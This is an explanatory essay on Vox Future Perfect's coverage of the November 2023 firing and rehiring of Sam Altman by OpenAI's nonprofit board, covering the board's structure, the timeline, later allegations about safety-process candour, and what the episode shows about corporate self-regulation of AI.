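# Vox Future Perfect's analysis of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

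## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who at Vox wrote about it?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were losing their seats. The board belonged to a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, benefits humanity. Investors had no vote on the board. People with little interest in boardroom quarrels followed this one because it tested whether a charity's directors could overrule the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

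Future Perfect, the Vox section that covers the world's largest problems, published its analysis in November 2023, after Altman had secured his return. Editor & Publisher also ran the opening paragraphs, under the headline *OpenAI's board may have been right to fire Sam Altman*. The full headline adds "and to rehire him, too". The article traced the crisis to OpenAI's founding mission of building AI smarter than humanity while also keeping it safe. It called this dual mission "a fault line so deep and unstable" that a break was probably always coming.

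Kelsey Piper returned to the firing in 2024, in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*. Her main argument was that OpenAI could not legally just relabel a charity as a business, and that the charity would have to receive a fair price for everything it gave up, including control. She also argued that the board had every right to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but did it in a "shockingly clumsy" way.

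Piper was by then a contributing editor at Future Perfect. She had reported on OpenAI for six years and had interviewed its founders as far back as 2019. She also wrote about vaccines, climate change and factory farming. Sigal Samuel, who covered OpenAI for the same section, writes mostly about the ethics of AI.

### The charity and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced that it aimed to "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI companies and international law, contrasts these words with what followed. The promise also had some legal weight, since Piper found the same phrase in OpenAI's application to the US tax authority for nonprofit status.

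Building AGI looked likely to cost billions, more than donors give to a research lab. Sutskever told Piper in 2019 that OpenAI had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit". In March of that year, the founders set up a business, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. They described it as a "capped-profit" company, meaning investors could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in.

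For most investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Someone whose $1 million stake grew to $300 million would have kept $100 million, and the rest would have gone to the charity. Very few investments return that much, so the cap would usually have made no difference. It was meant for the case in which OpenAI built what it said it was building and the proceeds became a sizeable part of the world economy. The founders wanted that money to reach people who had not invested.

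By 2023 the structure had more layers. The charity owned and controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled the capped-profit business, now called OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company for employees and investors owned most of that business. Microsoft had put in about $10 billion in cash and computing credits and held a minority share. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a report in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, put that share at 49 percent. The charity's directors therefore controlled a business owned mostly by investors and employees.

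Microsoft had no seat on the board. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), published in Fortune on the Monday of the crisis, explained that the largest investor therefore could not tell OpenAI what to do. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so a board vote was enough to remove him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasted this with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's position as an owner makes him impossible to fire.

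Two documents described how the directors should use this power. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, says that the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interest, and company directors usually owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. In a notice on its website, OpenAI also advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit.

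Sources disagree about whether the 2019 arrangement protected the charity or weakened it. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) says the nonprofit status began to erode with the creation of OpenAI LP, but notes that the new company was legally obliged to pursue the charity's mission. Piper remembered Brockman and Sutskever being enthusiastic about the model in 2019 and thinking other companies might copy it. On paper, at least, they had a case, because investors had no power to overrule the board. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, complained that reporters missed this point altogether and covered Altman as the star of a technology company, when the company existed to serve a charity's purposes.

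### Six directors, four votes

The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board before the crisis, which reduced it to six directors.

| Director | Other role in November 2023 | Part in the firing | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost job and seat | Chief executive again, no seat |
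| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Lost seat, then quit | Back at OpenAI, no seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to remove Altman | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to remove Altman | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre | Voted to remove Altman | Off the board |
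| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur | Voted to remove Altman | Off the board |

OpenAI's bylaws, in force since January 2016, allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or advance notice. The board had six members, so a majority was four, exactly the number who opposed Altman. With all nine seats filled, they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd.

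The written-consent rule also explains how the board could remove its own chair, Brockman, without his knowledge. He was not among the four directors who made the decision.

According to a commenter on *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the empty seats went unfilled because Altman's side and the other side could not agree on new directors, and the board shrank while they argued. The same commenter believed that Altman, counting on Sutskever, had meanwhile tried to push Toner out. This is an outsider's reconstruction from press reports, and other participants objected that even with Sutskever, Altman had only three votes out of six. Under the rule just described, a tie removes nobody, so the pressure on Toner would have had to work by getting her to resign, which is roughly what the commenter replied.

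### From Friday to Wednesday

The board probably decided to fire Altman the day before it announced the decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account from DeepLearning.AI, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November. At noon on Friday the 17th, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Shortly afterwards, Brockman learned in a separate call that he was off the board, though the directors wanted him to stay on as president. That evening he posted the message he had sent to staff: "based on today's news, i quit". Fortune (2023) reported this sequence from Brockman's own posts, so it is one side's version, but no competing account of the calls has replaced it.

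The board said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. It did not say what he had been less than candid about. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours.

By Saturday, November 18, the directors were already discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but let the deadline pass without doing so. In an internal memo obtained by the news site Axios, OpenAI told staff that "malfeasance" had not caused Altman's firing, but gave no other reason for it.

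Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday the 19th to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted them both back. This was awkward for the board because it had appointed her and because, according to a later DeepLearning.AI account, she had earlier shared doubts about Altman with directors and helped document his conduct. At one meeting, she and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within thirty minutes. The board instead replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly declined.

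On Monday the 20th, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research unit at Microsoft and that colleagues could join them. OpenAI's employees then circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and the two men returned. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that more than 95 percent of employees had signed by mid-afternoon. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed, or 97 percent. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the firing three days after telling Altman about it on the call.

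Piper was wrong to write later that this change of heart left the directors who had fired Altman in the minority. Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held three of its four seats. Even on the old six-member board, they would have made up half. They kept their legal power until the end of the crisis but gave way to pressure from staff and investors.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. On the night of 21 to 22 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman's return. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, copied out the short statement the same day. In it, OpenAI named a "new initial board" of three, with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, alongside the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Shear, who had been in the job for about two days,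 wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the three board members who ousted Altman were gone. Three members did leave, but D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed and was the only member of the old board on the new one.

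### The interests of the people telling the story

Vox describes Future Perfect as "effective altruism-inspired". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and its priorities include the risks of advanced AI. Two of the four directors who fired Altman, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out on the day of the firing, in the thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. McCauley sat on the board of the British charity Effective Ventures, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement.

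Those ties were part of the dispute before the press covered them. The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI executives worried about the company's links to the movement after Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous adherent, was convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A commenter on *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* added, citing the Journal, that about two days before the firing, executives discussed shedding the association in an internal chat channel that included Sutskever.

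So a publication with roots in effective altruism was judging a decision that directors from the same community had helped make. Future Perfect was likely to take the directors' fears about AI more seriously than most of the technology press did, at a time when investors and founders were condemning the board. That sympathy may have made its writers quicker to see a case for firing Altman, but it does less to explain the other half of the headline, the case for his return.

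Vox's financial ties could bias its coverage toward OpenAI rather than against it. Its parent company, Vox Media, later signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI, as several other publishers did. Piper disclosed the agreement in her 2024 article and said that Vox's reporting "remains editorially independent". The article itself is some evidence of that, since she describes the members of OpenAI's new board as capable people but adds that Altman had handpicked them so that they would not get in his way.

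## Was the board right to fire Altman, given its duty to humanity?

Future Perfect based its case for the firing on the board's duty to act for humanity's benefit. In the opening that Editor & Publisher reprinted, the Vox section argued that building advanced AI and keeping it safe will sometimes require different decisions, because the technology could harm people in many ways, from entrenching bias to enabling bioterrorism. OpenAI's directors were responsible for making those decisions.

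Not everyone agreed that the directors' first duty was to humanity. In December 2023, Toner told the press that a company lawyer had warned the directors they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner considered this an intimidation tactic. Toner argued that the nonprofit's mission came first. Her argument was stronger, since a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and OpenAI's business was a means to that purpose.

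The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) was more cautious. It found no sign that any director stood to gain personally from the firing, but left open whose interests the directors should have considered. It also said that one possible motive, keeping an "effective altruist" bloc in office, would have been disloyal. If that was the directors' aim, it failed within a week, when Toner and McCauley agreed to give up their seats.

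The bylaws allowed the board to dismiss Altman, and the lawyers who later reviewed the decision agreed that it had the authority. Whether the dismissal was justified is harder to establish and requires a standard. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional*, proposed that a nonprofit board has cause to act when its chief executive fails the mission, a standard that fits the Vox argument. Under it, the directors could have had good reason to fire Altman even if he had made OpenAI a fortune and broken no law. But they would need to point to something he had done, and in November 2023 they did not. Future Perfect accordingly claimed in its headline only that the board "may have been right".

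### Did the directors fire Altman over safety?

That week, Future Perfect knew the board's purpose and had its announcement, in which the directors said Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" but did not accuse him of doing anything unsafe. Future Perfect inferred a connection between the board's purpose and the firing, writing cautiously that the tension in OpenAI's mandate "appears to have helped precipitate" the crisis.

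Others drew the same inference. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps* presented the firing as a clash between people who wanted to move fast and people who feared the risks. Sutskever had told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, and Platformer reported that some took this as a sign that safety was the cause.

Two people inside the company denied that the board fired Altman over safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", as quoted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Lightcap was not a director, so he was passing on what he had heard. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, had asked why the board removed Altman. "The board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety,"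 he wrote, adding that their reasoning was "completely different". His post is quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, a Wired article from that week. Shear's account is stronger evidence than Lightcap's, because the directors had just hired him and he had no obvious reason to play down a safety dispute.

At the end of November, Toner said the directors had wanted to be able to supervise the company, not to slow its work. This explanation was already public the weekend of the firing, when the blog post *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* quoted a reporter whose sources said some directors "couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman was saying".

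The directors probably didn't fire Altman to stop a particular model or because they thought he was moving too fast, since nobody has produced evidence of either motive. But distrust of a chief executive is hard to separate from safety at a company like OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo did not work in the laboratory. To judge whether a model was safe to release, they had to know what it could do, which tests staff had run and who had approved the results. Most of that information reached them through Altman. If he told them that a review had taken place when it had not, they could unknowingly approve a release that had not been reviewed and have no reason to investigate.

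Nathan Labenz was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, for dangerous behaviour before its release. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* he described taking his worries to a director, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. Labenz did not think he had caused the firing, but his story suggests that at least one director was relying on management for a basic sense of what the company had built.

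To justify firing Altman by their duty to humanity, the directors needed to show that he had misled them about something that mattered to OpenAI's mission. Distrust alone was not enough, because any company's board needs honest reports from its chief executive, and executives everywhere shade the truth a little.

### Toner's paper and the struggle for a majority

The first specific charge to emerge concerned Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a research paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. They compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, which had delayed releasing its chatbot to avoid speeding up an AI race. Altman objected that a director's criticism carried a lot of weight, and that it came while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI.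 The Columbia Journalism Review treated the quarrel as part of a wider disagreement about AI risk.

A chief executive may reasonably be annoyed when a director publicly praises a competitor. But the charge against Altman, as the blogger thezvi summarised it in *OpenAI #12*, is that he then lied to directors about what other directors had said in order to force out one he disliked.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a quotation Willison posted on the day of Altman's return, argued that removing Toner would have turned the three votes Altman hoped to control into a majority of five. Altman and his allies could then have filled the empty seats with people who agreed with him, and those people would have chosen later directors. Gwern was reasoning as an outsider, and the plan needed the vote of Sutskever, who in fact voted against Altman. But the directors could make the same calculation, which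 gave them a reason to treat the attempt to remove Toner as an attack on their ability to oversee Altman at all.

Altman gave a partial reply in March 2024. He said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and should have handled it with more grace and care. He apologized, but did not accept that he had lied.

This charge rests on better evidence than most of the others, because the people who say Altman misled them spoke with him directly and could compare what he had told each of them. The quarrel over a policy paper was not directly about the safety of any AI system. It still matters to readers who care only about dangerous models, because a board chosen by the chief executive is unlikely to stop him later.

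### "Did not mandate removal"

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024, the day it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The lawyers concluded that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have fired him. But conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it, as it does in most decisions to replace a chief executive.

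The lawyers traced the firing to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". OpenAI has relied on this sentence ever since. It is consistent with what Shear and Toner have said, and it is evidence against the view that the directors had discovered a dangerous product. But it doesn't rebut the claim that Altman gave them false reports about safety procedures, because directors with no complaint about a product can still object to being misled about whether anyone had checked it.

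In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, WilmerHale also found that the directors had fired Altman on a shortened timetable, "without a full inquiry", and without giving him a chance to respond to their concerns. This is the most damaging finding in the summary for the board's case, because it would hold even if every charge against Altman were true.

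It is hard to know how much weight to give the rest. WilmerHale is an established firm and interviewed the old directors. But its client was the board that had taken Altman back, and the published summary left out what he had said or done to lose the directors' trust. In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the review had never produced a written report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers believed or whether they looked at the safety approvals.

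### What Toner said about the approvals

Toner gave her fullest public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that after years of similar incidents, all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Fortune (2024) quoted this remark and her claim that Altman had lied to get her off the board. As examples, she said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

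OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, sent the podcast a statement. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject and pointed to the WilmerHale review. His reply was about motive and did not address Toner's factual claim about safety processes.

Toner's claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran before OpenAI, had fired him looks weaker. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied that Altman was fired. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a blogger's notes on the interview, gives Graham's account that he asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and Altman chose OpenAI. The New Yorker later reported that Graham had privately told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of its investigation. Toner had no first-hand knowledge of what happened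 at Y Combinator, so this dispute is weak evidence about her reliability on the board meetings she attended.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed insiders for a book, provided the missing detail on safety in 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve risky changes before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

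Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An employee told the directors about it in a hallway, after a long meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft skipped the review, so the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors. He may not have thought it important. That would be a harder way to explain the three enhancements, because he had made a definite statement about them that Toner could check against a record.

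Of everything that has come out, the story of the enhancements best supports Future Perfect's argument, because the board was relying on an answer about a safety procedure and the answer was wrong. The story does not prove that Altman lied, since he could have been careless or have misunderstood what the joint board had decided. The directors did not fire him until about a year later, so it looks more like one of a long list of incidents than the reason for the decision. Toner also described it that way.

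### The memos and the lawsuit

Much of that list came from Sutskever and Murati. In March 2024 the New York Times named both as major sources of the board's information. thezvi's *OpenAI: The Board Expands* notes that Murati strongly denied this. But in her memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024), she wrote that she had given Altman critical feedback directly and had shared it with directors when they asked.

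In October 2025, Sutskever had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people concerned and knew some only secondhand.

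The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described about 70 pages of memos from the autumn of 2023, with a list of Altman's alleged faults that began with "Lying". The allegations included deceiving colleagues and directors about safety protocols. The length of the memos shows that the directors were not acting on a whim. It is weaker evidence that the allegations are true, because the memos drew largely on one executive's files and are closer to one person's account than to several. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run safety projects. This may explain why he and the directors got on badly, but it does not address the allegation that he deceived them.

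Murati is therefore the most important witness, and she has never fully taken either side. In April 2026 she testified in Musk's case that she had been concerned about Altman's leadership, but that his removal had put the company in danger of falling apart. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, adds Toner's testimony that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that she was the wind. Murati explained that she supported Altman's return because OpenAI would have collapsed without him. That could be true whether or not he was honest, so her support doesn't show that the charges were thin, though people often take it as a sign that they were.

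Some of Altman's colleagues seem to have had a similar complaint years earlier. Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed about 260 people for a book on OpenAI, wrote that after the 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them it would. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 recounts this in its article on the book, *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Amodei's colleagues became Altman's competitors, so they are not neutral. Still, they had no part in the quarrel over Toner's paper, and like her, they complained that an arrangement turned out to be different from what Altman had described.

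### Was distrust enough?

Thezvi argues that if the later reporting is accurate, the directors had a duty to fire Altman but handled the firing badly. WilmerHale's lawyers, who saw more of the evidence, thought the board was free to fire him or keep him. The lawyers' position is easier to defend. The directors had good reason to stop taking Altman's word on safety, and a charity that exists to make AI safe cannot ignore that problem for long. But they had other options. With four votes out of six, they could have removed Altman from the board and kept him as chief executive. They could have appointed new directors or required safety staff to report directly to the board. They could also have hired a law firm to test Murati's screenshots and hear Altman's side before firing him.

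The directors answer that none of this would have stayed secret. Toner said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything in his power to stop them, and Sutskever testified to a similar fear. The fear was reasonable, since they had seen what happened when Altman wanted Toner gone. Their majority also depended on Sutskever, who had sided with Altman for years and soon did so again. An inquiry lasting several weeks might have produced a case that the staff could believe, but the board might also have lost the fourth vote it needed to act.

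## Why did the board take Altman back, and could that serve its mission?

According to Future Perfect's headline, the board "may have been right" both to fire Altman and to rehire him within five days. These judgments seem inconsistent at first. If Altman's dishonesty was bad enough to justify firing him on Friday, he had done nothing to correct it by Tuesday.

An ordinary company could easily defend such a reversal. In November 2026, the board of the chip maker Nvidia removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later. Fried (2026), in *Harvard Law professor*, a column for Fortune, supported the reinstatement, arguing that corporate governance should promote shareholder value. OpenAI's directors could not use that argument, because their charity did not exist to enrich shareholders. They needed a reason to think humanity would be better off with Altman back.

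One such reason is that the alternative to Altman's return, closing OpenAI, could make AI more dangerous. This reason holds even if no one thought better of him. According to Fast Company Middle East, if OpenAI closed, its staff and technology would move to Microsoft or to start-ups, where managers answer only for profit and no mission statement obliges them to consider safety.

On this view, the directors' options had changed, though their duty had not. On Friday they thought they were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday OpenAI looked unlikely to function without him. Altman could either run the company under a nonprofit board or do similar work at Microsoft, with many of the same people and without a nonprofit overseeing them.

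Shear, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, took much the same view. Fortune (2023) quoted him calling Altman's return "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", though this is little more than the opinion of a well-placed participant.

The argument holds only if most of the staff were willing to leave and the work would have been less safe at Microsoft than under a chief executive the directors did not believe. It also requires that the next board had enough influence over Altman to be worth saving.

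The claim about Microsoft is the least examined of these. A move to Microsoft would have disrupted the research for months, and someone who thought AI was advancing too fast might have welcomed that. But if Hagey is right about the GPT-4 test in India, Microsoft could hardly be trusted on safety. At OpenAI, an employee who learned of the test could at least tell directors whose duty was to the mission, a duty Microsoft's directors did not have.

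### Why the power to fire Altman was not enough

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes this alongside a remark by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

The board could legally have refused to take Altman back. OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) pointed out that neither Microsoft nor any executive could stop the board when it acted. But the directors could not make about 770 people keep working for Altman's replacement.

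A researcher who resigns alone gives up colleagues, a project and perhaps a good deal of money, but several hundred who leave together for the same employer keep their colleagues and can rebuild much of the project. The staff letter made leaving together plausible, and each new signature made it less risky for the next person to sign.

Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and reconstitute the company, as Piper later wrote. It also had leverage over OpenAI that did not depend on a board seat. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* noted that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of its $10 billion investment, mostly in computing credits. OpenAI still needed the rest. Microsoft could accept OpenAI's failure if it hired the staff.

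Other investors had less leverage. Mollman (2023) writes in *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* that they "raced to reinstate him". Fast Company Middle East mentioned a report that they had considered suing. A lawsuit would have been awkward because OpenAI had warned them in writing to think of their money as something like a donation. But they could refuse to invest more.

OpenAI's staff had their own money at stake. The company was preparing a tender offer, which would let employees and early holders sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees of private companies have few other ways to turn their shares into cash. Piper wrote that the timing of the firing looked likely to disrupt a chance for staff to sell millions of dollars of stock. She thought OpenAI's founders had failed to foresee how little corporate governance law would matter once employees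 had so much money depending on the next round of fundraising.

To hold out against all this, the directors had to persuade the staff that the firing was worth the damage, but they barely tried. In a memo quoted in Defector's *What The Shit Is Happening With OpenAI And Sam Altman?*, the board told employees that the firing was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Employees knew what they stood to lose, but nobody would tell them what Altman had done. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also describes directors who were reluctant to give reasons and failed to win over executives or staff.

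The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, their main source, who was running the company that weekend. If so, protecting her did them little good, since she was the first person to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, as 中国企业家杂志 recounts from Hao's book.

### Why did the staff sign, and would they have left?

The firing put a real share sale at risk, but the idea that employees signed because of the sale is a guess. Some employees had much more to sell than others, and someone with nothing to sell could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence, or reluctance to be the only one on their team who hadn't.

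凤凰网科技's *罢免AI巨头CEO不容易* (2026), a Chinese report that compares Altman's return with Huang's, blames founder worship. It argues that venture capitalists have spent 15 years promoting the idea that founders are uniquely suited to lead their companies. They often give founders extra votes, though neither Altman nor Huang had any. Founder worship may explain why investors took Altman's side so quickly, but it is a weaker explanation for a researcher who worked with him every week.

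Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* gives a more specific explanation. After ChatGPT took off, OpenAI moved computing power from its research groups to keep up with demand. This strengthened employees who wanted to sell products faster and annoyed those most worried about safety. By the time the directors asked the company to trust them, it had been moving away from their priorities for a year.

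Some employees may have believed that keeping the team together was the best way to serve the mission. But about 700 employees had signed a letter saying they would work for Microsoft, and Willison (2023), in *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, thought the letter dented their image as "plucky independents" who were building for humanity and keeping AI out of corporate control.

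Some of the employees who threatened to resign were probably bluffing. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the share sale gave employees a reason to stay as well as a reason to want Altman back, because a mass walkout would have wrecked the value of the shares they hoped to sell.

I would not put much weight on this.

Brockman and three senior researchers had resigned before employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft's job offer meant that anyone who followed them didn't have to worry about finding work. Even if many of the signers were bluffing, losing a third of the staff, including the people who understood its largest models, might have crippled OpenAI.

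Whether the directors were right to take Altman back depends on how likely a mass departure was otherwise and how good the terms of his return were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping Altman out and the staff in was worth 100 to the mission, a mass departure was worth nothing, and Altman's return under a weakened board was worth 50. Taking him back is then the better bet if the chance of a mass departure is above 50 percent. If his return was worth only 20, the chance has to be above 80 percent. The directors could therefore have been right to give in even if the threat was partly a bluff, provided they got decent terms.

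### Murati and Toner on the danger of collapse

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said that she had acted quickly once she realised the directors' decision could be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. 凤凰网科技, reporting Bloomberg's coverage, called this the clearest explanation of the reversal so far.

Mira Murati has no obvious reason to flatter Altman. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. In recorded testimony that the court heard in May 2026, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). So a senior insider distrusted Altman and still wanted him back, which is close to the position in Future Perfect's headline. She does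 have an interest in this account, though, because it credits her with saving the company.

Murati describes a collapse that was already under way when she noticed it, but Toner's remark about Murati and the wind implies that the outcome depended partly on Murati. She could have told the staff that the directors had reasons for firing Altman, because she had supplied many of those reasons herself.

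The documents from the lawsuit don't make Murati's position much clearer. Field writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her supporting documents "mostly confuse her own story". AIChief, a website that retold Field's report, counted 78 text messages over 14 hours from the Sunday evening, and thought Murati had switched to Altman's side almost at once.

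Both women can be right. By Monday, with Murati and nearly all the staff against them, the directors had good reason to expect a collapse. On Friday, a collapse may still have been avoidable. Toner's account puts some of the blame on Murati, but the directors erred first by making her interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision in public.

### What the board kept

The directors got better terms by holding out. On Saturday they had been ready to resign outright, but the final agreement left D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it and included an investigation. Ten days after the firing, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described the result as "a barely modified status quo", though one in which the new board and the investigation could still cause Altman trouble.

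Microsoft welcomed the new board, which Nadella called a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Fortune (2023) relayed a report that he and Altman both wanted seats for their side on a larger board. After the board expanded in March 2024, thezvi observed that investors had no seat on it and that the new directors were not clearly Altman's allies, but Piper later described them as Altman's choices. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because directors who trust a chief executive look much like directors who are biding their time.

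The board clearly lost experience, since three of the four people who had compared Altman's statements with one another, and sometimes with the records, were gone. Their successors had the same legal right to dismiss him, but they also knew that the staff might leave if they used it. Piper wrote of an arrangement with "power on paper and none in practice". That slightly overstates the problem, because the old directors did win some terms, though these were little in exchange for the three seats they gave up.

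The board might have won as much without firing anyone. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Toner said the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". Removing Altman only from the board would have served that aim and been much harder to fight, because he would still have had a job to lose. Few employees would have moved to Microsoft over a seat on a charity's board, and investors would have had little reason to abandon the share sale.

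Altman might well have fought back anyway, as the directors feared. But the crisis ended with him as chief executive, off the board and under investigation. The directors' four votes could have put him in the same position on the Thursday before the firing, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would still have been on the board to read the investigators' findings.

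## Can a company's own structure restrain it from building unsafe AI?

OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of their business so that the charity could stop it when profit and safety conflicted. That plan failed, and Future Perfect wrote, in a passage carried by Editor & Publisher, that OpenAI "was probably always going to reach a breaking point". If so, a more honest chief executive or a calmer board would only have delayed the crisis.

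Six months later, Piper (2024) described the failure more precisely in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, writing that the board could fire Altman, "but it couldn't make the move stick".

### The case against self-regulation

The legal scholars Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) took the argument further in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, published on the law and security site Lawfare on 28 November. They called meaningful self-regulation "a chimera", especially when it relies on clever corporate forms.

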